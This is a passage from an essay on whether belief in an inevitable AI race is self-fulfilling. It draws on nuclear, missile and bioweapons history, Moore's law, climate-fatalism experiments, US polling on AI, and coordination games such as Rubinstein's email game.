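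The multiples, Dafoe's argument and AI's history make it likely that somebody will eventually build advanced AI, provided that it is possible and people keep doing research. They support the "soon" claim only if we assume that something like the present effort continues. The chance model can't test the claim that rivals will build it "regardless of us", because the model assumes that no researcher's effort depends on anyone else's.

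Suppose five equal teams would take ten years on average to build advanced AI, and one of them withdraws. If the other four carry on as before, the average wait rises to twelve and a half years. If they are relieved and halve their efforts, it rises to twenty-five. If they each work a quarter harder to compensate, it stays at ten. In all three cases, Ogburn and Thomas could have found records of the same five teams working on the invention, so such records don't show how much one team's withdrawal would delay it.

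## Have mistaken beliefs about rivals driven races before?

The archives of old arms races can sometimes show how one side would have reacted if another had withdrawn, which a list of inventors can't. Governments that raced in secret have since opened many of their files, so historians can compare what each side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing. An unfounded fear would have been self-fulfilling if it led one side to build weapons and the rival built its own in response.

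### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the American one. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as their government moved from research to production. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans did, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but it also supported the faster American project that Compton already wanted.

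Germany was losing interest in the bomb at about the same time. The German army gave up its small uranium project in early 1942 to concentrate on weapons it could use sooner. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, cost 2 billion dollars. They reckon that, relative to the size of each country's economy, a mark was roughly equivalent to a dollar, so the German effort was about one two-hundredth the size of the American one.

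Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function. They disagree with the historian Mark Walker, who thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. But they and Walker agree that the German state never attempted the huge industrial effort a bomb required.

Compton's fear was still reasonable in 1942. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an all-out project by about mid-1940, and the Americans couldn't be sure it hadn't.

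British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Like the Americans who wanted a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, he was mainly worried about what would happen if his country came second. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American intelligence mission called Alsos, examined German papers captured at Strasbourg. He later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring.

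By Wellerstein's account, only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory because Germany had given up on building a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In a 1985 memoir, *Rotblat Account*, he wrote that he had no reason to stay once it was clear that the Germans had given up. The reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral worries about the work. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

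Rotblat wrote this forty years later, and his biographer Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than the memoir suggests. But none of the reasons Rotblat lists for staying depends on Germany. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project was so large and expensive that nobody would have considered stopping it. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the start of the project much better than its last year, when the war with Japan, rivalry with the Soviet Union and the money already spent were enough to keep it going.

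Germany never responded to the American project, and its intelligence services apparently had no idea how big it was. The Soviet Union did respond. In early 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Stalin approved a small project that September. The historian David Holloway estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on it in early 1945 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018). After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

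A mistaken fear of one country helped to bring about a real race with another. That fear is only part of the explanation, because before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, Soviet physicists had already estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Holloway thinks they could have gone ahead without the secrets Soviet spies brought from the West, though more slowly.

The Allies could have used Flerov's method in reverse. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggests they had time for other work. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working for the British, read the papers from the first few years and found signs that there was "no crash program". Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied the papers systematically.

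### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies soon reported that the Soviet missile programme might already be on a "crash" basis. The CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that report. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon be far ahead in ICBMs.

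The American estimates were much too high. The 1960 forecasts below come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 forecasts come from the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The last row comes from a late-1963 estimate, also published by the State Department, and excludes launchers at the Soviet test range.

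| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Later finding | 4 | 105 to 120 |

Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a smaller model. But Soviet propaganda kept up the impression of a large force, and most American analysts believed the Soviets had one. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth because they started from different assumptions.

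The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, gave the highest figures each time. Somebody leaked its estimate to Congress, and the gap became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary the following January, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he needed only three or four weeks to find that the gap was in America's favour. The United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. When he let this slip to reporters, Republicans called for a rerun of the election, perhaps as a joke. He insisted that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith.

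The American build-up continued even after the United States stopped believing in a missile gap. In November 1962, well after satellite photographs and other intelligence had settled the question, McNamara recommended a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. He explained that missiles ordered that year would take five to seven years to arrive, so he had to plan for what the Soviet Union could build by then. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case".

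Politics at home also pushed up the number of missiles. The general in charge of America's nuclear bombers and missiles wanted 10,000 Minutemen and the head of the Air Force wanted 3,000, while Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 might be enough. McNamara said Congress constantly pressed him to buy more. These people all faced the same rival, so fear of the Soviet Union alone can't explain why they disagreed so widely.

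The Soviet Union then built up its own forces. McNamara recalled that by the end of the decade it had perhaps 1,500 to 1,800 strategic warheads. He thought a Soviet leader facing twenty American warheads for every one of his own would have been "scared to death". In 1962 he had told President Kennedy that the Air Force wanted some of its missiles for a first strike that would destroy most Soviet weapons before the Soviets could use them. McNamara rejected the idea, but Soviet fears of a first strike had some basis. In the US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he spoke of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" and warned that heavy American missile defences would give the Soviets a strong reason to build more missiles to get past them.

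But the Soviet Union had started work on its second ICBM in about 1958, before most of the American build-up, and American analysts believed that its leaders had always wanted several hundred launchers. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes both superpowers as unwilling to accept inferiority and eager for an advantage. Both would probably have built large missile forces anyway, and the false alarm is more likely to have affected the timing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the American rush to build ICBMs made them arrive sooner, and that better intelligence could have delayed them.

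### The weapons America had given up

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about American biological weapons. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories to other uses. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal to ban such weapons but changed its mind in 1971, and the two superpowers signed a treaty the following year.

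Yet the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to run a project that genetically engineered germs that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Soviet officials seem to have thought the Americans were cheating too. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, think the Soviets increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

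In the late 1960s, American intelligence began a secret campaign to deceive the Soviet Union by falsely implying that the United States had a hidden biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling the campaign "a horrendous mistake". They say only that it may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held, and that this belief gave the Soviet programme "impetus, if not legitimacy".

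The belief could have been an excuse. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for decades before Nixon's announcement, and genetic engineering offered the prospect of weapons that nobody else had. A government that wanted a secret advantage might have expanded its programme even if it had believed Nixon, since such weapons could be worth more if its rival had none. The evidence that the belief affected the amount of anthrax is much stronger than the evidence that it affected whether the programme existed.

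America's restraint was real, expensive and public, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Anyone who hopes that one AI developer could get others to slow down by slowing down first has to explain why the result would be different. America's restraint may have failed because the Soviets could not verify it. The treaty had no inspections, and the United States was spreading stories that made its restraint harder to believe. Inspections and honesty might have worked if those were the main problems, but nothing Nixon did at home would have been enough if the Soviet leaders wanted the weapons regardless.

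### Moore's law

Shared expectations can also set the pace of an industry without anyone being wrong about a rival. Moore's law, under which chips keep doubling in density, began as a 1965 forecast by Gordon Moore, who later helped to found Intel. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) argue that the law held so well because companies, researchers and governments judged their own and one another's progress by it, and worked to reach the values it predicted. In their view, the technical steps of making chips can't explain how well it held.

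Chipmakers depend on many suppliers. A company that makes the machines for printing circuits has to start designing the next one years before anyone can use it, and the effort is wasted if the makers of lenses and chemicals aren't ready in time. The industry was therefore in much the same position as van Huyck's students, whose pay depended on the lowest number that anyone in the group picked. A public timetable gave each company a reason to expect the others to be ready. From the early 1990s the American industry wrote these expectations down in "roadmaps", which set out what each part of the industry had to achieve and by when.

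Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how forecasts like this one organise work. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two of the field's founders, argue that a forecast about a technology outlines roles for people who have not yet taken them up. Once enough people accept the forecast, meeting it becomes a requirement, and a company that misses the date has failed even if its chips are excellent. Mads Borup and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 2006, describe how expectations attract money and allies to a technology before anyone knows whether it will work. They also note that people close to the research are often less certain about it than people further away.

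Moore said much the same about his law. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that it became something that "almost drove" the industry instead of only recording its progress.

There are two reasons to doubt that Moore's law came true mainly because people believed it. First, Intel profited from the law. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed it partly as a business tool, to sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. Second, smaller components made chips cheaper and faster, so companies would have competed to shrink them even without the law.

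Moore's law may also not have held as well as people think. Mollick (2006) calls it the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but finds the praise for it "curiously out of place" given its actual record. Moore changed the doubling time from one year to two in 1975, and being able to revise the prediction made it easier to fulfil.

Moore's law differs from a claim that rivals will build something "regardless of us", because the companies knew the pace depended on them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable, and credits engineers' hard work and market incentives as well as the expectation that the law would hold. The roadmaps are good evidence that competing companies can organise their work around a shared date, but weaker evidence of how much slower chips would have improved without one.

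### Kennedy's forecast

On March 21, 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He added that he could imagine as many as twenty-five in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India, which had tested a device the year before.

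Kennedy did not present this future as certain. He was trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and he warned that it would happen "unless the talks succeeded", according to a report from that May, NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban*. In a June speech, reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he argued that a test ban would help against "the further spread of nuclear arms". That summer, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water. More than ninety governments had signed by September, according to Kennedy (1963) in *The President's News Conference*.

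This looks like one of Merton's suicidal prophecies, which fail because people act on them. Kennedy could use the forecast to argue for a treaty, which he had to persuade his own generals and many senators to accept. But the talks had begun years before the forecast, so it may have helped them along but didn't start them. A country with no plans to build a bomb also gave up little by signing. China, which did have such plans, refused to sign and tested its first bomb in 1964. France, already a nuclear power, refused too. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* describes how Kennedy won votes for it with compromises that encouraged such tests.

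Kennedy's forecast may also have been too high from the start. A bomb is expensive and can frighten a country's neighbours into building their own, and many of the countries that could have made one were already under American protection. These reasons for restraint would have existed without his warning. So the fact that fewer countries than he feared built a bomb isn't enough to show that the warning defeated itself. Historians would need to find governments that were going to build one and changed their minds because of the warning or the treaties it encouraged.

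### From false alarms to races

The fear of a German bomb, the belief in a missile gap and the Soviet suspicion of Nixon were all mistakes about a rival, and each helped a government justify more weapons. None is a clear case of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Germany never built a bomb and the United States never restarted its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union did build many more missiles after the missile gap, but it had probably intended to build many anyway.

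Secrecy may explain part of the difference. Germany could not respond to an American project it knew little about, and Biopreparat was hidden too, whereas both superpowers openly displayed or boasted about their missiles. A false belief about a rival can be self-fulfilling only if the rival notices how the other side acts on it. AI developers are closer to the missile builders in this respect, because they announce their models and data centres. They hide their training methods better, so rivals are less able to react to those.

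In two of the cases, the feared country helped create the false belief. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missiles, and American intelligence made up an American germ weapons programme. AI companies are also tempted to exaggerate, because claiming to be close to superintelligence may attract investors, but their competitors hear the claim too.

Learning the truth did not stop the work at Los Alamos after Strasbourg or in the Pentagon after 1961. By then the projects had other purposes and powerful supporters. This fits the payoff view of why a race continues, even if a mistake helped to start it. It also suggests that correcting a false belief about a rival does the most good before anyone has spent much money acting on it.

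These cases can't show how often false beliefs start races, because writers who want to warn against racing look for races that rested on mistakes, and those make the best stories. False alarms that led to nothing are the hardest to find, because nobody had much reason to write about them. Some fears were also correct. Flerov was right about the Americans, as was anyone in Washington who feared in 1945 that Stalin would build a bomb. Governments also underestimate their rivals. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union soon found large deposits of uranium in eastern Germany and tested a bomb in 1949.

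People who think they are in an arms race should doubt it if 60% of past races began with a mistake about the rival, but they would usually be right if only 1% did. To estimate the share, historians would have to start with a list of rivalries compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out, and then check both sides' files.

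## What does research on climate fatalism suggest about calling AI unstoppable?

Nobody can find out how many missiles the United States would have built if senators had been better informed about the missile gap. The effects of messages about climate change are easier to test. Psychologists can randomly assign different messages to thousands of people and compare what those people do next.

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is also a shared danger. Carbon dioxide warms the planet whoever emits it, much as an AI that escaped control could harm people who had no part in building it. In both cases, restraint would work only if many countries and companies held back, and people who propose it are often told that it is too late or that others will carry on regardless. Fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever one does, is a familiar worry among climate campaigners.

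### Twelve arguments for delay

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) identifies twelve arguments made by people who accept that climate change is real but want to do little about it or leave it to somebody else. The arguments fall into four groups: shifting responsibility to others, promoting solutions that would change little, emphasizing the downsides of climate policies, and surrender, which is the claim that nobody can still prevent serious climate change.

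Several arguments for delaying climate action have close counterparts in AI. "Whataboutism" means pointing to a bigger culprit, as when the British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing smelters in a country that produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide. The "free rider excuse" is the claim that others will take advantage of anyone who acts first. Josh Manuatu, president of the Australian Young Liberals, said that if Australia stopped emitting altogether, other countries "would simply increase their emissions". Karnofsky similarly fears that AI companies just behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

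Surrender can mean arguing that societies are unable to change enough, or that disaster is already certain. Amodei made the first argument when he ruled out a substantial slowdown. William Dally of Nvidia told a Senate hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", which resembles the climate doom argument that it is too late, but doesn't predict disaster. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which quotes him, observes that believing in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier. If AI will arrive regardless, nobody has to decide whether to allow it.

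An argument about AI isn't wrong just because it resembles an excuse about the climate. Lamb and colleagues accept that the arguments on their list often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. China does emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, and a rival laboratory may well keep developing AI if others stop. In *Intent in climate delay discourses*, Lamb and Mattila (2025) look for ways to tell whether a speaker intends to delay policy, since the same words can express a citizen's legitimate concern. Lamb and colleagues didn't measure how often people use the arguments on the original list or what effect those arguments have.

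### Does hopelessness make people do less?

In two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay.

The surveys can't show that the fatalism caused the inaction. A man who doesn't intend to give up his car may find it comforting to believe that giving it up would achieve nothing. His fatalism would then be an excuse, as Biggs suspected of the beliefs behind Merton's unequal schools, and changing his mind wouldn't make him give up the car.

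In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They assigned each person either one of eleven messages or exercises meant to encourage climate action or, for comparison, a passage from a literary text. One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and chose whether to share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They could also earn up to eight real trees, one for each page of numbers they searched for certain combinations.

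The gloomy message raised the share of people willing to pass on the fact by about 12 percentage points, more than any other message. But it also led people to plant fewer trees, and it lowered support for climate policy among those whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65.

The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may simply have run out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues still found some of the reductions after accounting for the time spent. They suggest that people who had just faced the scale of the danger may have found planting a tree futile, but they didn't test this.

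Another of the messages countered fatalism more directly, because it was about collective action that works. It strengthened belief in climate change among doubters and raised support for climate policy among people who already believed at least moderately. None of the messages increased tree planting. The effects on opinion were small, with no message raising average policy support by more than 2.6 points out of 100.

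In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave a different task to people from the same project in six countries. Participants repeatedly chose between resting for ten seconds and spending those seconds clicking boxes to earn more money for charity. Half the time the charity cut carbon emissions, and half the time it fed the hungry. Both options took equally long, so impatience couldn't explain the choice. The rate of choosing to work for the climate charity, minus the rate for the food charity, was about 3 percentage points higher among people who had seen the gloomy message than in the comparison group.

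So the message that seemed to discourage tree planting slightly encouraged clicking. Neither result is very secure. Of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task, Cutler and colleagues kept only 3,055, mostly because the others had missed too many choices. This may have excluded the people who give up easily. The measure is also relative to work for the hungry, so it would rise if gloom made people do less of that work.

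In 2025, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared another set of messages. Asking people to imagine their own future actions strengthened their intention to act. Telling them the size of their carbon footprint, an approach that major environmental organisations promote, did not motivate them.

O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, tried to protect people from gloom instead of exposing them to it. They showed about half of 521 British adults a short video warning that some headlines manipulate emotions, for example by writing "climate apocalypse" for "climate crisis". The others watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through an imitation social media feed. The warning made people better at telling doom headlines from ordinary climate news, by 0.68 standard deviations, and they shared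 fewer doom headlines. But their intentions to reduce their own emissions hardly differed, averaging 3.32 on a five-point scale against 3.28 for the others.

In both groups, people who found the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less for the climate. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that campaigners should think carefully before using such headlines. But the experiment can't show how the headlines affected intentions, because every participant saw them. Right-leaning participants found them more manipulative than left-leaning participants, and people's politics could also affect how much they want to cut their emissions.

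None of these experiments compared people who had heard that climate change was unstoppable with people who had not. The message in the 63-country experiment described how bad the consequences would be, and someone can believe all of it and still think there is time to act. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence for Amodei's remark that belief in doom is self-fulfilling.

### What people think other people want

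Someone who thinks humanity could stop climate change may still believe that too few other people want to. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people misjudge what most others privately think. College students, for example, tend to overestimate how much their fellow students approve of drinking.

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to guess what percentage of the country worried about climate change or supported various policies. Participants underestimated support for the policies, compared with polls from the same year that described them in the same words. Economists found a similar gap when they surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about giving up part of their income to fight climate change.

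| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change (US) | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes (US) | 67% | 37% |
| Supports a Green New Deal (US) | 66% | 38% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land (US) | 80% | 43% |
| Would give 1% of their income to fight global warming (125 countries) | 69% | 43% |

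Between 79% and 88% of the Americans guessed too low on each question. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but even Democrats thought that only a minority held each of these views. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points on average, and people who hadn't finished high school were off by 28.

Guesswork explains part of the gap. People who have no idea often answer "about half", which is an underestimate if the truth is 80%. But pure guesswork would produce averages near 50%, and the actual averages were nearer 40% because many people answered about 25%. The respondents may also have been estimating something other than poll results. People can tell a pollster they support a carbon tax without giving anything up, and Americans who had never seen Congress pass one could reasonably doubt that two thirds of the country really wanted it.

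Sparkman and colleagues suggest that the misjudgement may be self-fulfilling. People who think few others agree with them keep quiet and don't organise, so politicians feel little pressure to act, and the absence of a law then seems to confirm that few people want one. The survey measured the misjudgement but not its effects, so this remains a hypothesis.

If that is right, telling people the truth should change what they do. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested such a correction as one of eleven messages. It had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share, and people who received it planted fewer trees. The effect on planting became positive when the researchers adjusted for the time the message took, but they hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Cutler and colleagues found that the same correction made people more willing to work for the climate charity, but the result was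 barely statistically significant, and fell just short of significance after they adjusted for age and gender. The evidence was stronger when they used a mathematical model to estimate each person's motivation.

Planting trees may be the wrong test for a stag hunt, because a tree absorbs as much carbon whether or not anyone else plants one. Learning that others care therefore gives nobody a new reason to plant. In a stag hunt, a correction could raise someone's estimate that others will cooperate above their tipping probability. A campaign for a new law is more like a stag hunt, since it achieves little unless enough people join. But sharing a fact online was the closest thing in the experiment to joining a campaign, and the correction didn't increase that either.

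### What the public expects of AI

Most Americans expect advanced AI to arrive, and most oppose developing it under current conditions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67% thought that someone would develop "superhuman AI", and 23% thought that the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, including 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait for confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. At least 31% of the sample must therefore have both expected superhuman AI and opposed developing it under current conditions.

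The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports a separate 64%, the share of respondents who wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. A larger share, 73%, supported slow and heavily regulated development. Respondents read descriptions of AI's benefits and dangers before giving their opinions, which may have influenced them. But Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll also supported the figure for superintelligence.

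In this survey, 77% of the people who knew most about what AI can already do expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of those who knew least. They were also more worried about losing control of it and more supportive of strict regulation. This is the opposite of what we would expect if calling AI inevitable made people give up on controlling it. Knowledge could explain both attitudes, so the survey doesn't show that expecting superhuman AI makes people want rules, but it does show that the two can go together.

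Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than average to think that something would prevent superhuman AI (36%), and nearly half supported unrestricted development. Perhaps people who want the technology worry that the government will take it away.

People can also expect someone to develop AI while thinking that it could be stopped, and the survey doesn't show how many of the 67% thought that nobody could stop it.

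In later polls, most Americans said AI was developing too fast. In February 2026, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a poll reported that October, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Many people who think AI is developing too fast would not support a ban. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), which reports a September poll, describes Americans as wanting to slow development but not stop it.

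These answers don't suggest that the public is resigned. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) contrasts the industry's talk of inevitability with a growing backlash, and describes a graduation crowd booing a speaker who called AI "the next Industrial Revolution". The October poll also gives little sign that voters care about the race as much as their politicians do. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, although President Trump had resisted a slowdown for fear of giving China an advantage.

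Pollsters could ask Americans what share of the country thinks AI is moving too fast, as Sparkman and colleagues did for support of climate policy. If people guess 40% when the true figure is 64%, supporters of a slowdown may be keeping quiet because they think they are in the minority. But people may guess correctly, since newspapers have reported polls on AI widely and AI divides the parties less sharply than climate does.

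No published experiment seems to have compared the behavior of people told that advanced AI is unstoppable with that of people told it isn't. Researchers could run one without lying to anybody. *I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again*, an experiment from 2025, gave supporters of climate action accurate accounts of the 2023 United Nations climate conference. One version presented it as a success because countries had acknowledged for the first time that they needed to move away from fossil fuels. Another presented it as a failure because they had not committed to phasing those fuels out. A similar experiment on AI could use the 1963 nuclear test ban, which made an exception for underground tests. Accurate accounts of the ban could support either the view that governments can restrain a dangerous technology or the view that they can't.

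### Citizens and executives

An experiment like that on the public would leave out the people who decide how fast to build AI. Climate studies test ordinary citizens, who are right to feel that they have almost no individual influence over the world's climate. The head of a leading AI company has far more influence over the pace of AI and only a few competitors to worry about. A message that discourages a citizen might have no effect on such an executive, or the opposite effect.

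Believing it is too late to prevent climate change also has a different effect from believing that rivals will build advanced AI anyway. The first belief leads people to do less because they conclude that effort is wasted, while the second leads developers to build faster because they conclude that restraint is wasted. A better parallel would be two companies drilling into the same underground oil field, each pumping as fast as it can because the other will take whatever it leaves. A more cheerful message wouldn't solve their problem, because hopelessness isn't causing it.

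Motives differ too. Hardly anyone wants to emit carbon dioxide for its own sake, whereas AI companies want the technology they call inevitable. Persuading worried citizens that climate change is stoppable removes an obstacle to what they already want to do, but developers persuaded that AI is stoppable would still have profit and curiosity as reasons to build it.

The climate research is more relevant to voters and officials, who would have to support limits on AI before any government imposed them. Like climate fatalists, they have a reason to do nothing if they believe that nothing will work. Politicians can also misjudge what voters want. Sparkman and colleagues cite research finding that many congressional staff underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. Senator Blumenthal may have made the same mistake when he set aside calls for a pause in AI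 development. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

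## What can a public statement do that private doubt cannot?

A politician who underestimates how many voters want slower AI can correct the mistake alone by reading a poll. Developers have a harder problem. Even if Alder and Birch have each privately learned that the other would rather hold back, neither knows that the other has learned this, so either may still race for fear that the other will.

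### The email game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described an "electronic mail game" in which two players can exchange any number of confirmations and still fail to coordinate.

In a version about AI, Alder can slow down only if its board agrees. There is a 50% chance that it will, and only Alder learns the answer. If the board refuses, Alder races. If the board agrees, Alder's computer automatically emails Birch to say so. Birch's computer confirms, Alder's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each company then decides whether to race, knowing only which emails reached it. The payoffs are those of the simple stag hunt (3, 2, 1 and 0), so a company races if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

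If Birch receives nothing, it thinks there is a 91% chance that Alder's board refused, so it races. If the board agreed but Alder receives no confirmation, either Alder's email was lost (a 10% chance), or it arrived and Birch's reply was lost (90% of 10%, or 9%). The chance that Birch never got the email is therefore 10/19, or about 53%. Birch races if it never got the email, so Alder races too. Birch can work this out, so if it gets Alder's first email but not a second, it thinks there is a 53% chance that its reply was lost and Alder is racing, and it races as well. The same 53% applies at every later step. Even if ten emails arrive, both companies still race, although each knows that the board agreed, knows that the other knows, and so on through several more layers.

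This depends on the tipping probability. If it were two thirds, Alder wouldn't race at a 53% chance of facing a racer, and both companies could hold back once a single email had arrived. As in global games, the problem arises where racing is already at least about as safe as restraint. It also requires each company to be certain that the other reasons flawlessly, and real executives would probably trust each other after an email or two. But private reassurance always leaves some doubt about whether the last message got through, and that doubt can matter when a company has a lot to lose by coming second.

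*Faulty Communication* extends the result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. AI companies would be in that position if Anthropic met OpenAI one week and Google the next.

### Making everyone see that everyone heard

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) illustrates the same problem with two co-workers riding home at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to invite them both for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If one hears the shout but can't tell whether the other heard, he stays on the bus. He may stay on even if he sees her look up, because she may not know that he heard.

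Chwe argues that public ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts solve this problem because they let each audience member know what the others know. He thinks this is why advertisers pay more per viewer for popular television programmes to sell things people want only if others want them too. In 1993, campaigners against domestic violence pressed NBC into giving them air time during the Super Bowl, when viewers could be sure that millions of others were watching.

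Chwe considers the objection that people seldom reason through layers of "I know that she knows that I know". The co-workers in the bus example don't have to. If they make eye contact as the friend shouts, both can see at once that both have heard.

His work also suggests that AI researchers may not have needed a public statement to learn about one another's fears. In a group where most people's friends know each other, news spreads slowly to outsiders, but members have a good idea of what their friends know. The people who build frontier models probably form such a group, since they move between a few companies. Government officials and researchers in China are less connected to this group, so a public statement could tell them more.

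Everyone must also understand the message the same way. If one company takes "pacing" to mean a six-month delay and another takes it to mean more paperwork, every company may know that all the others have endorsed pacing and still not know what any of them will do.

### Hidden doubts

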